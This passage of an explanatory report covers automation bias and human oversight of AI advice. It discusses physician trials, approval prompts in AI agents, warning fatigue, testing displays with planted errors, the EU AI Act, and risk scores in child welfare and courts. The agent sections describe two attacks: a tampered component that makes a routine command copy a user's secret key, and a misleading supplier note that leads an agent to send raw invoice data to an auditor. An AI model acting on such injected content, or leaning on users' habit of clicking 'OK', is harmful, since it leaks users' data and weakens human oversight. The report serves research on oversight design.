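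A warning about a particular case can be more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

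The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it contained new information. Three other AI models from different families had rated the advice for each case, and the light showed their average rating. It takes a moment to read and requires no action from the physician. But it will show green for any mistake that all the models share, and people will probably stop paying attention to a light that is nearly always green.

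### What people do with approval prompts

The newest forced check is in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and takes its own steps to carry out a task, such as editing files or sending email. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source systems worked this way. One coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and they write that users become "OK-button machines". Many systems also offer an "always allow" button, which ends the interruptions by giving the agent lasting permission.

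Users have good reason to stop reading approval prompts, because the prompts often leave out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run a routine command to build a program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components, the same command could also copy the user's secret login key. The prompt shows only the command, so even reading it carefully wouldn't reveal the attack.

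Experienced users check some requests more closely than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. People were fairly comfortable giving an agent limited, low-risk access and much more guarded about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, what the action could lead to and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that the user is tired of being asked.

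### Which prompts stop unsafe actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four prompts for requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A misleading note from a supplier causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and only the file's history shows the problem.

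Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of the four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
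| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from putting the source data beside the request. NASA's pilots had wanted this when they asked for the weather and charts to appear automatically. The last step organized the same facts around a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events behind it. People decided faster with this statement than with the log, but its effect on unsafe approvals is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement didn't help when the problem ran through several intermediate files, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

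The experiment used an even mix of safe and unsafe requests, which understates the drawbacks of the fuller prompts when unsafe requests are rare. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the combined statement would stop about 31 more unsafe actions over 10,000 requests. It would also make people refuse about 580 more harmless requests and take about 47 more hours, or an hour and a half for each unsafe action stopped. That is worthwhile if the action would have sent customer records to a stranger, but not if it would have misfiled a document.

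Yan (2026) tested one possible remedy, asking users less often, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the review to a model, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

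Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The group with rules also blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action. "Ask" accounted for 114 of the 140 rules, so users still made most of the decisions. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules.

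Fewer prompts therefore didn't lead people to refuse more. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why. Perhaps people who had set up rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, and took a prompt as a sign that the rules were working.

Another approach changes the choices on the prompt. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, replaced a blanket "always allow" with limited versions, such as permission to search one folder. The 16 participants in their study gave these lasting but limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave blanket ones with the ordinary prompt. This should reduce later interruptions and keep the agent within bounds if people choose sensible limits.

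Zhong and colleagues remove most of the prompts. Their software holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user reviews them all together, so the user judges what has happened instead of guessing what a command will do. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded just as often with fewer user interactions. A final review works only for changes the user can still reverse, so it doesn't help once a password has leaked.

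### How quickly a check becomes a click

Security researchers studied this decline before AI agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, 2018) describes a field experiment in which 102 students downloaded and rated phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. About a third of the warnings contained one of these permissions.

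The students saw fewer than five warnings a day. At the start they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end they refused 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing. The refusal rate partly recovered after a break of a day or more.

At least part of the decline came from students no longer taking in a familiar screen, because attention to the changing warnings declined less even though both groups had the same experience of ignoring warnings. Students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, which would make ignoring it a reasonable response.

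Students stopped reading the warnings gradually. The model fitted to the data implies that people with the fixed warning would refuse about 76% of risky apps after 35 warnings, or a week and a half of use, and about 54% after 71. These figures come from students rating apps and shouldn't be used to set a quota for a hospital, but they show that a handful of identical checks a day can be too many if none ever seems to matter.

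### Which checks to require

Professionals may tolerate more friction than students do. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people in medicine and law to accept some friction, whereas in routine use people "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". But even willing operators have limited time, so a designer should first remove the checks that don't need a person.

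If the user should always refuse an action, such as an agent's attempt to delete the only backup, the software should block it. If a change is easy to undo, the user can review it later with the others. A required check makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse and depend on information the software doesn't have. For example, the dispatcher should have to check the weather for diversions where the planner's report is old and fuel is short, not for every diversion with a poor landing rating.

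The check should require operators to enter something they can get only from the data. "Enter the crosswind from the latest report" is better than a box labelled "I have checked the weather", because the system can compare the entry with the report and a supervisor can see whether people are reading it. A correct entry still doesn't prove that the dispatcher noticed a conflict with the recommendation. Some students in the life-support experiment missed such conflicts even after opening every reading.

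Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when it is better to ask about fewer cases. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day. Someone shown the short prompt every time would stop 45% of the unsafe requests, if they performed as people did in the study. If software instead picked out ten requests a day and showed the fuller prompt for those, the person would stop 76% of the unsafe requests among them. Asking about only ten is safer if the software picks out at least 59% of all unsafe requests. Reading ten fuller prompts would take under six minutes a day, compared with nearly two hours for 200. This estimate depends on people reading the tenth prompt as carefully as the volunteers did, and Yan's results give some reason to doubt that they would.

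No experiment has established how many checks a person can make before checking becomes routine, and the number probably depends on how often a check finds an error. An organization can find its own limit by occasionally inserting a case with a known error, withdrawing it before anyone acts on it, and counting how many operators catch it. If fewer catch it each month, they are being given too many checks or the wrong ones. The inserted errors may also help keep operators alert, as one early false diagnosis seemed to do for the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment.

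## Testing a display before it is used

The tester has to plant wrong ratings and recommendations, because otherwise the test cannot show whether operators catch them. The tester also has to record what operators look at and decide, and compare them with people who work without the system's advice. Asking operators how much they trust the system is easier, but it can't replace any of these steps because trust is only loosely related to behaviour.

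### Choosing the cases and planting the errors

The test cases should come from the buyer's own records. To test the diversion planner, an airline could take 100 past diversions and have experienced dispatchers agree on the best airport for each, without seeing the planner's advice. NASA's published analysis lacked such an independent judgement. The test cases should include easy ones, near-ties and ones where the operator has information that the system lacks.

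A test should count wrong ratings and wrong recommendations separately, because operators find them through different checks. The planner might rightly recommend Cheyenne but show 55% when the true figure is 40%. A dispatcher can find that mistake by opening the weather data. Or the planner might recommend Pueblo, with every landing figure correct, when a sick passenger needs the trauma centre near Cheyenne. The dispatcher can't find that mistake in the weather data and has to look at other airports. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real failures, such as an old weather report or a missing storm, because operators may easily spot a figure changed at random.

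A single overall error rate doesn't describe a test well enough. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) describes an experiment in which 130 people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while a detector warned them of threats in drone photographs from 100 sites. In every group, the detector flagged 80% of the threats and 40% of the empty sites. The groups differed only in the number of threats, which ranged from 10 to 50. The detector was right 62% of the time in the group with 10 threats and 70% of the time in the group with 50, but the share of alarms that were real rose from 18% to 67%. A vendor's test report should therefore give the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, as Chung and Yang do.

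### Including people who work without the advice

Some operators should handle the same cases with the source data but no rating or recommendation. Comparing their results with those of operators who use the display shows whether it improves decisions. The unaided results also show how hard the planted errors are to avoid. If only half of the unaided dispatchers find the right airport in some case, and half of those using the display do too, the display hasn't made them worse. The unaided operators should be chosen at random because volunteers may differ from the rest, as they may have in Anthropic's trial.

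A tester can also have each operator answer first, see the advice and then answer again. This shows when advice changed an answer, and whether the change was for better or worse. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used this method with 75 people, who each tried 40 times to recognize which of two pictures they had seen before. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, 20 used this sequence.

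Asking operators to answer before they see the advice wastes some planted errors, because only advice that contradicts the first answer can reveal reliance. If operators choose between two options and are right 75% of the time on their own, about a quarter of the planted errors will match a mistake they have already made. People who answer first have also done the whole job before they see the display, so they may use it differently from people who see the advice at once. If the product will show its advice immediately, the test should too, with a separate group working unaided for comparison.

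### Recording what operators look at

The software should log every source page and alternative that an operator opens, in order, with the time spent on each. Operators need to use the finished screens during the test. Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, tested displays for traffic management and concluded that whether people sought more information could depend more on how the interface looked than on the effort of reaching that information. A prototype with the right menus but rough graphics could therefore mislead testers about how often operators will check the ratings.

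A log entry proves only that the page was on the screen. In the life-support experiment, most of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Chung and Yang's results also suggest that checking more doesn't always improve performance. The participants who trusted the detector least checked its verdict against the images at 78% of sites and scored 402 out of 500 for detection. The largest group checked at 51% of sites and scored 387, which was not significantly different. The group that checked more also did worse at the joystick task, scoring 562 out of 1,000 against 695. The extra checks may still have caught some errors, because the detection score fell with every second a participant took to report a threat, and slower reports could have cancelled out a gain in accuracy. A tester should therefore score accuracy and time separately.

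The tester can check whether operators take in what they open by occasionally blanking the screen and asking for the crosswind or the age of the weather report. Operators will then know that someone is checking what they read, so these questions should come near the end of the test. A method they are less likely to notice is to change the source page. The tester can show half the dispatchers who open the weather report a version that supports the recommendation, and the other half a version that contradicts it. If both halves accept the recommendation equally often, the report isn't influencing their decisions, however long they have it open.

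### Measuring trust separately

Trust is still worth measuring because it may help explain why operators behave as they do. But in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found that researchers measure several different things and call them all trust. A questionnaire may record how competent a person thinks the system is, how inclined they are to trust machines in general, or how willing they are to depend on this one. Behaviour shows the risk they actually take. Kohn and colleagues also criticize researchers who write their own questions without first checking that the questions measure trust. Buyers should ask which questionnaire a vendor used and what evidence supports it.

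*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), the most direct recent comparison of trust and checking, found almost no correlation between them. Pyae asked 153 chatbot users, most of them students, how much they agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.15 to 0.17. About 37% agreed that they trusted the answers, and 67% agreed that they double-checked. Pyae's view is that people check answers as a matter of routine, whether or not they trust the chatbot.

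The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and nobody observed whether people really checked. When Pyae leaves out five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation becomes -0.12, with an interval from -0.28 to 0.04, so people who trust more may well check slightly less. Even a correlation of -0.28 would account for only about 8% of the variation in how much people said they checked. A vendor couldn't use trust scores to predict checking, with or without those five people in the data.

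In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature rated how far they trusted its summaries without additional human checking. The researchers do not treat a high rating as evidence that people would skip checking, even though the question mentions it.

Trust ratings also depend on whether people's own answers are right. Yang and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every answer in their picture experiment. Trust fell further after the aid was wrong if the person's final answer was also wrong, and it rose more after the aid was right if the person's first answer had been wrong. Two groups could give the same system different ratings because one was luckier or better at the task. Failures also changed trust more than successes did, so the tester should vary where in the session the planted errors fall.

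### Operators whose trust changes in different ways

An average trust score can hide operators who respond to the same system in opposite ways. Chung and Yang asked for a rating after each of the 100 sites and fitted a model to each person's ratings:

expected trust = (a + g × successes) ÷ (a + b + g × successes + h × failures)

Here *a* and *b* are the good and bad expectations a person brings to the task, and *g* and *h* are the weights the person gives to each success and each failure. The researchers then grouped people by their average trust and by how closely their trust followed the model.

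The largest group, 91 people whom Chung and Yang call "Bayesian decision makers", adjusted their trust steadily. Another 25, the "disbelievers", had low trust throughout. The trust of the remaining 14, the "oscillators", swung widely. On average, a failure weighed about 15 times as much as a success for disbelievers, but slightly less than a success for the Bayesian group. With those average values, 70 successes and 30 failures would leave expected trust at 0.16 for a disbeliever and 0.68 for someone in the Bayesian group.

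These groups differed in how often they checked, so trust and behaviour are related. Repeated trust ratings during a task may reveal more than a single general survey question. But judging by the published test result, group membership accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in checking. Within the Bayesian group alone, individual checking rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

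Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's group from seven personal characteristics, such as neuroticism and expectations of technology, and were right 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian" for everyone would have been right about as often, because 91 of the 130 participants (70%) were in that group, though it would never have identified a disbeliever or an oscillator. The predictions are therefore less useful for selecting or training operators than their accuracy suggests. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, people's general tendency to trust didn't predict how much they relied on AI advice. A buyer learns more by watching each operator handle the test cases, and should ask for the spread of results between operators as well as the average.

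### Analysing right and wrong advice separately

Suppose an airline tests two displays on 100 cases each. The advice is right in 75 cases and wrong in 25, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the correct choice.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% (67.5 cases) | 95% (71.25 cases) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40% (10 cases) | 30% (7.5 cases) |
| Correct decisions overall | 77.5% | 78.75% |
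| Wrong advice accepted | 15 cases | 17.5 cases |

Display B leads to more correct decisions, but it also lets more wrong advice through. Signal detection theory can separate the change in sensitivity from the change in bias towards agreeing. The calculation uses *z*, which converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 1.28 for 90%. Sensitivity (*d′*) and bias (*c*) are then

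d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Operators using Display A accept 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. Their sensitivity is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and their bias (*c*) is −½ × (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. With Display B, they accept 95% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice, so their sensitivity is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 and their bias is −½ × (1.64 + 0.52) = −1.08. A negative *c* means a tendency to accept.

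Operators with Display B are therefore slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but they are also much more willing to agree, so they accept wrong advice more often than operators with Display A. If both groups had the same bias as operators with Display A, those with Display B would accept about 91% of right advice and reject about 42% of wrong advice, both higher than with Display A. The designer of Display B should try to keep whatever improved sensitivity and find out what made operators more willing to agree.

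The airline's choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In every 100 cases, operators using Display B reject correct advice 3.75 fewer times than those using Display A, but accept wrong advice 2.5 more times. Display B is therefore better only if accepting wrong advice does less than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. If it does five times as much harm, and rejecting correct advice once counts as one unit of loss, the total loss is 82.5 units with Display A and 91.25 with Display B.

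The answer can change again if the system is more accurate in service than in the test. If 95% of its advice is right and operators behave as they did in the test, Display B avoids 4.75 needless rejections per 100 cases and adds 0.5 accepted errors. Display B is then better unless an accepted error does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. However, operators may behave differently when errors are rarer.

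A strong tendency to agree isn't a fault in itself. Berger and colleagues show that it improves decisions when the system is more accurate than the person. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which in the terms used here becomes

best c = ln(wrong advice ÷ right advice × harm of accepting wrong advice ÷ harm of rejecting right advice) ÷ d′

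With 25 wrong and 75 right recommendations and equal harms, the best bias for operators with Display A is ln(1/3) ÷ 1.03 = −1.07. At −0.77, they don't agree enough. If an accepted error does three times as much harm as a needless rejection, the best bias is 0, and they agree far too much. (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats correcting an error as the "hit", which reverses the sign of *c*, so buyers should check the definition before comparing two vendors' figures.)

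The formulas don't work for an operator who accepts all or none of the planted errors, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the number accepted and one to the total. Someone who accepts none of five planted errors then has an acceptance rate of 0.5 ÷ 6, or 8%. The tester should apply the same correction to the acceptance rate for right advice.

### How many errors to plant

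Estimating the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject, takes far more planted errors than most small trials contain. If the true rate is *p*, the number of planted errors needed to estimate it to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence is about 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ m². For a rate of 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.01, or about 92 planted errors.

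| What the test should establish | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| A catch rate of about 40%, to within 10 points | 92 |
| The same rate, to within 5 points | 370 |
| A difference between catch rates of 40% and 30%, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 350 for each display |
| A catch rate above 95%, if operators miss none | 59 |

These numbers are right only if decisions are independent, but an operator who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. Suppose each operator sees five planted errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2. The tester then needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many decisions, so 92 decisions become about 166, which requires 34 operators. Different operators should see different errors where possible, because otherwise the result may depend on a few unusually easy or hard cases.

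Small differences in sensitivity are even harder to establish. Reliably distinguishing a *d′* of 1.12 from one of 1.03 would take about 21,000 independent decisions with each display, by the standard formula for the uncertainty in *d′*. An airline would do better to treat the two displays as roughly equal in sensitivity and compare their expected losses.

### How a test can mislead

Planting enough errors for a test usually makes them much more common than they will be in service. At one error in 20 cases, a dispatcher has to work through 100 cases to see five, so testers save time by raising the rate. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the detector was wrong at 30 to 38% of sites. Operators who have just caught a mistake probably look harder for the next one, and one early false diagnosis seemed to have this effect on students in the life-support simulation. The catch rate in such a test is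 therefore likely to be higher than it will be in service. One way to avoid this is to give some operators a long run of correct advice with a single error near the end, but this takes many more people because each operator supplies only one result.

The participants may also differ from the people who will use the display. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices. Experts have more knowledge to help them catch errors, but they may also have habits from an older system or less patience with extra screens, so it is hard to predict how their results will differ. The test group should include new and experienced operators from the place where the display will be used.

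Mistakes in a simulation, such as sending an aircraft to the wrong airport, don't harm anyone. Chung and Yang paid participants $20 plus a performance bonus of $2.50 to $10, which gives them some reason to be careful but isn't comparable to being responsible for passengers. Operators who know they are being recorded, however, may check more than they normally would. Including the rest of the job, with its queue of cases and interruptions, makes the test more realistic because checking then takes time away from other work.

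Short tests miss habits that take weeks to form. Chung and Yang's test of 100 sites took about half an hour, but students in the phone-app study gradually stopped reading warnings over three weeks. A second session after a month of use would detect some of this decline, but detecting the rest requires monitoring after release.

With a sample as small as NASA's twelve pilots, a vendor may report "no significant increase in overreliance" as if it meant no increase. Before the test, the buyer should state the largest tolerable increase in accepted errors. The display passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit.

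### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's provision on automation bias doesn't require a test of this kind or set a catch rate. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to keep in mind that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

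These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For aviation, the regulation requires those who write the EU's safety rules to take the Act's requirements into account.

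Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty is partly misplaced because it falls on providers, while deployers control some causes of the bias, including workload, motivation and organization. They also expect a breach to be hard to prove, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased operator would have decided. A test with planted errors avoids that problem because the tester knows the right answer and can compare operators with an unaided group.

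Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Providers that follow these standards can presume they comply with the matching requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems was ready, and it covered quality management. Until there is a standard on human oversight, a buyer who wants evidence that operators will catch errors has to write the test into the contract.

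## How caseworkers, courts and officials use risk scores

Public officials who see a risk score but make the final decision themselves treat the score very differently. Some child welfare teams almost never change their minds because of one, while Spanish police accept about 95% of the ratings they are given. The difference probably depends most on whether officials have already examined the case before seeing the score, and on whether the score determines how closely anyone will examine the case. Most of these studies recorded what officials decided but not what they looked at, so they are weak evidence about how officials check the scores.

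### What child welfare teams say about a score

In the United States, teachers, doctors and relatives report suspected child abuse to a hotline, and staff have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the authorities would remove them from home within two years. It used official records of the family's past but nothing from the new report.

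The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial view before opening the score. Half the physicians in the heart-sound experiment also made their own judgment first.

The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in between. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, but staff discussed only the number from 1 to 20. This can mislead, because the scale ranks children, and a score in the middle doesn't mean a medium risk. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35% chance. One team that was undecided about a family found a score of 8 uninformative, though they could have learned from it that the authorities rarely remove such children.

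When a score contradicted a team's view, staff usually explained why the tool was wrong. They decided against investigating one family with a score of 19 because its problems were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. Many of their objections were sound, since the tool had no information about an injury described in the new report. Other objections were mistaken, as when some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. Staff never questioned a score that matched their view, even though the tool lacked the same information in those cases.

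Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned not to investigate and then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Scores and decisions were not significantly associated, but the odds of investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The statistical estimate is imprecise, so the conversations are better evidence.

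Transcripts have limits too. The staff knew researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. The transcripts also would not show a caseworker silently rereading a family's history after seeing a surprising score.

### What hotline staff did with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. The county's hotline began showing staff a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. The county later found that the software had sometimes entered zeros in place of facts about a family, which made some scores too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

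Staff did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among families shown a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families investigated, the agency accepted more than half of the underrated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff chose well.

The tool also flagged families with a very high predicted risk of removal, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference suggests that staff resisted some of the mistaken flags, but the evidence is weak. A later analysis counted only 41 mistaken flags, so the true investigation rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%.

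Staff may have noticed that a score looked wrong, or they may have given the score little weight and judged the call and the records much as they had before 2016. The later analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), published under the same main title, helps to separate these explanations by comparing families with the same true score. Staff who followed the displayed score would have investigated families whose displayed score was too low less often than correctly rated ones, and staff who ignored it would have investigated both equally often. The odds of investigation were about 70% higher for the underrated families.

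These families must have looked worse in some way that the true score didn't capture, so the fault did not affect families at random. The study shows that staff used other information, but it can't show that they detected errors in the score.

The flag may have influenced staff more than the number did. After the tool arrived, the share of families investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose true score called for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Staff also seemed more likely to investigate families with a mistaken flag than similar families without one, and these investigations led to services less often. This pattern would be expected if staff relied too much on the flag, but the result comes from the same 41 cases and was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02).

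The staff in Allegheny County could still open the correct records, and many had learned the job before the score existed. New staff may have less protection. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without a tool. The senior workers investigated far more often at any score, so the difference may partly reflect their general caution.

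### Randomised trials of showing the score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether showing a risk score helps children. Their trial covered 4,681 children in another Colorado county over 17 months. Teams of about five people could see the scores of randomly selected families, and they wrote the score down in at least 73% of those cases.

The teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than low-scoring ones, and seeing the score barely changed this. But children whose scores were available had fewer hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). An agency that measured only how often decisions agreed with scores would have concluded that the tool had no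 effect.

The teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The number of investigations did not rise.

A risk score may help staff who don't follow it by improving how they check the rest of the file. Teams with access to the score wrote more often about who was in the family, and about what was new and what was old, with each increase about 4 percentage points. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history left staff free to concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

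This is the most hopeful explanation in the field studies, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers chose which words to count, and a team that has just seen a score based on family history may mention that history without examining it more carefully. The notes also don't show what the team read but didn't write down.

The trial also gives weak evidence that a score can correct staff bias. When teams didn't have the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than that for other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

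The teams in this trial saw the score after someone had read out the allegation but before they deliberated, whereas the Douglas County teams had already reached a view when they saw it. This difference may explain why the score seemed to shape discussion in this trial but mostly prompted objections in Douglas County. Neither study varied the timing, and the counties differed in other ways. If timing is the explanation, asking teams for a first judgement before showing them the score protects their independence but makes the score less likely to improve the discussion.

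Two other trials suggest that scores mainly lead staff to do more for high-risk children. In the Douglas County trial, which Eiermann and colleagues summarize, staff with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families but no more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records in a trial with 4,752 referrals. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

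*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a study without random assignment, compared one county's morning meetings, where the software could display the risk score, with its afternoon meetings, where it could not. It reports that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, and that the score's effects faded over time.

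This result is doubtful. Morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, and the researchers lacked reliable records of which session had handled each case before the tool arrived. They therefore couldn't establish how far the two sessions had already differed. One sentence in their findings also contradicts the abstract by attributing the overall effect to *more* investigations of low-risk families. (Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial.)

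### Judges who have other aims

A judge may depart from a risk score while agreeing that it is accurate. Sentences also have to reflect the seriousness of the crime, and a judge may treat youth as a reason for mercy even if young offenders are more likely to reoffend. Such a departure is hard to call underreliance, because the score covers only part of what the judge has to consider.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when courts began using risk scores in sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggested that they had other objectives. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Although the totals hardly changed, the scores affected individual defendants. In the working paper of the same title (Stevenson and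 Doleac, 2019), defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones.

A randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score at an earlier stage, when a judge decides whether to release someone who has been arrested or require cash bail. The judge received the score and its recommendations for a random selection of hearings (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Imai, Greiner and colleagues reported early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

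Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. There were signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. Grimon and Mills note that the published experiment evaluated only one judge, so the result may not apply to others. A judge who sees scores in some hearings may also use what they learn from them in hearings without scores, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

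The Dane County experiment can't show whether the judge considered the score and rejected it or hardly read it. A second trial, in Utah, could provide better evidence because, according to *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers have all the information that was available to the judges, including the written police statements. They can therefore examine whether departures from the score match facts in the file that the score leaves out. But such a match wouldn't prove that the judge had read the score.

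Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues that used mistakes people had made in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland as a natural test of how judges respond to wrong recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences but discounted those that were mistakenly high. Officials may therefore accept errors in one direction and resist them in the other, and an average rate of agreement would not show this difference.

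### Ratings that officials nearly always accept

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Officers complete a form with her, and the system calculates a risk level. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, police are trained to overrule the rating when the evidence calls for it, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time.

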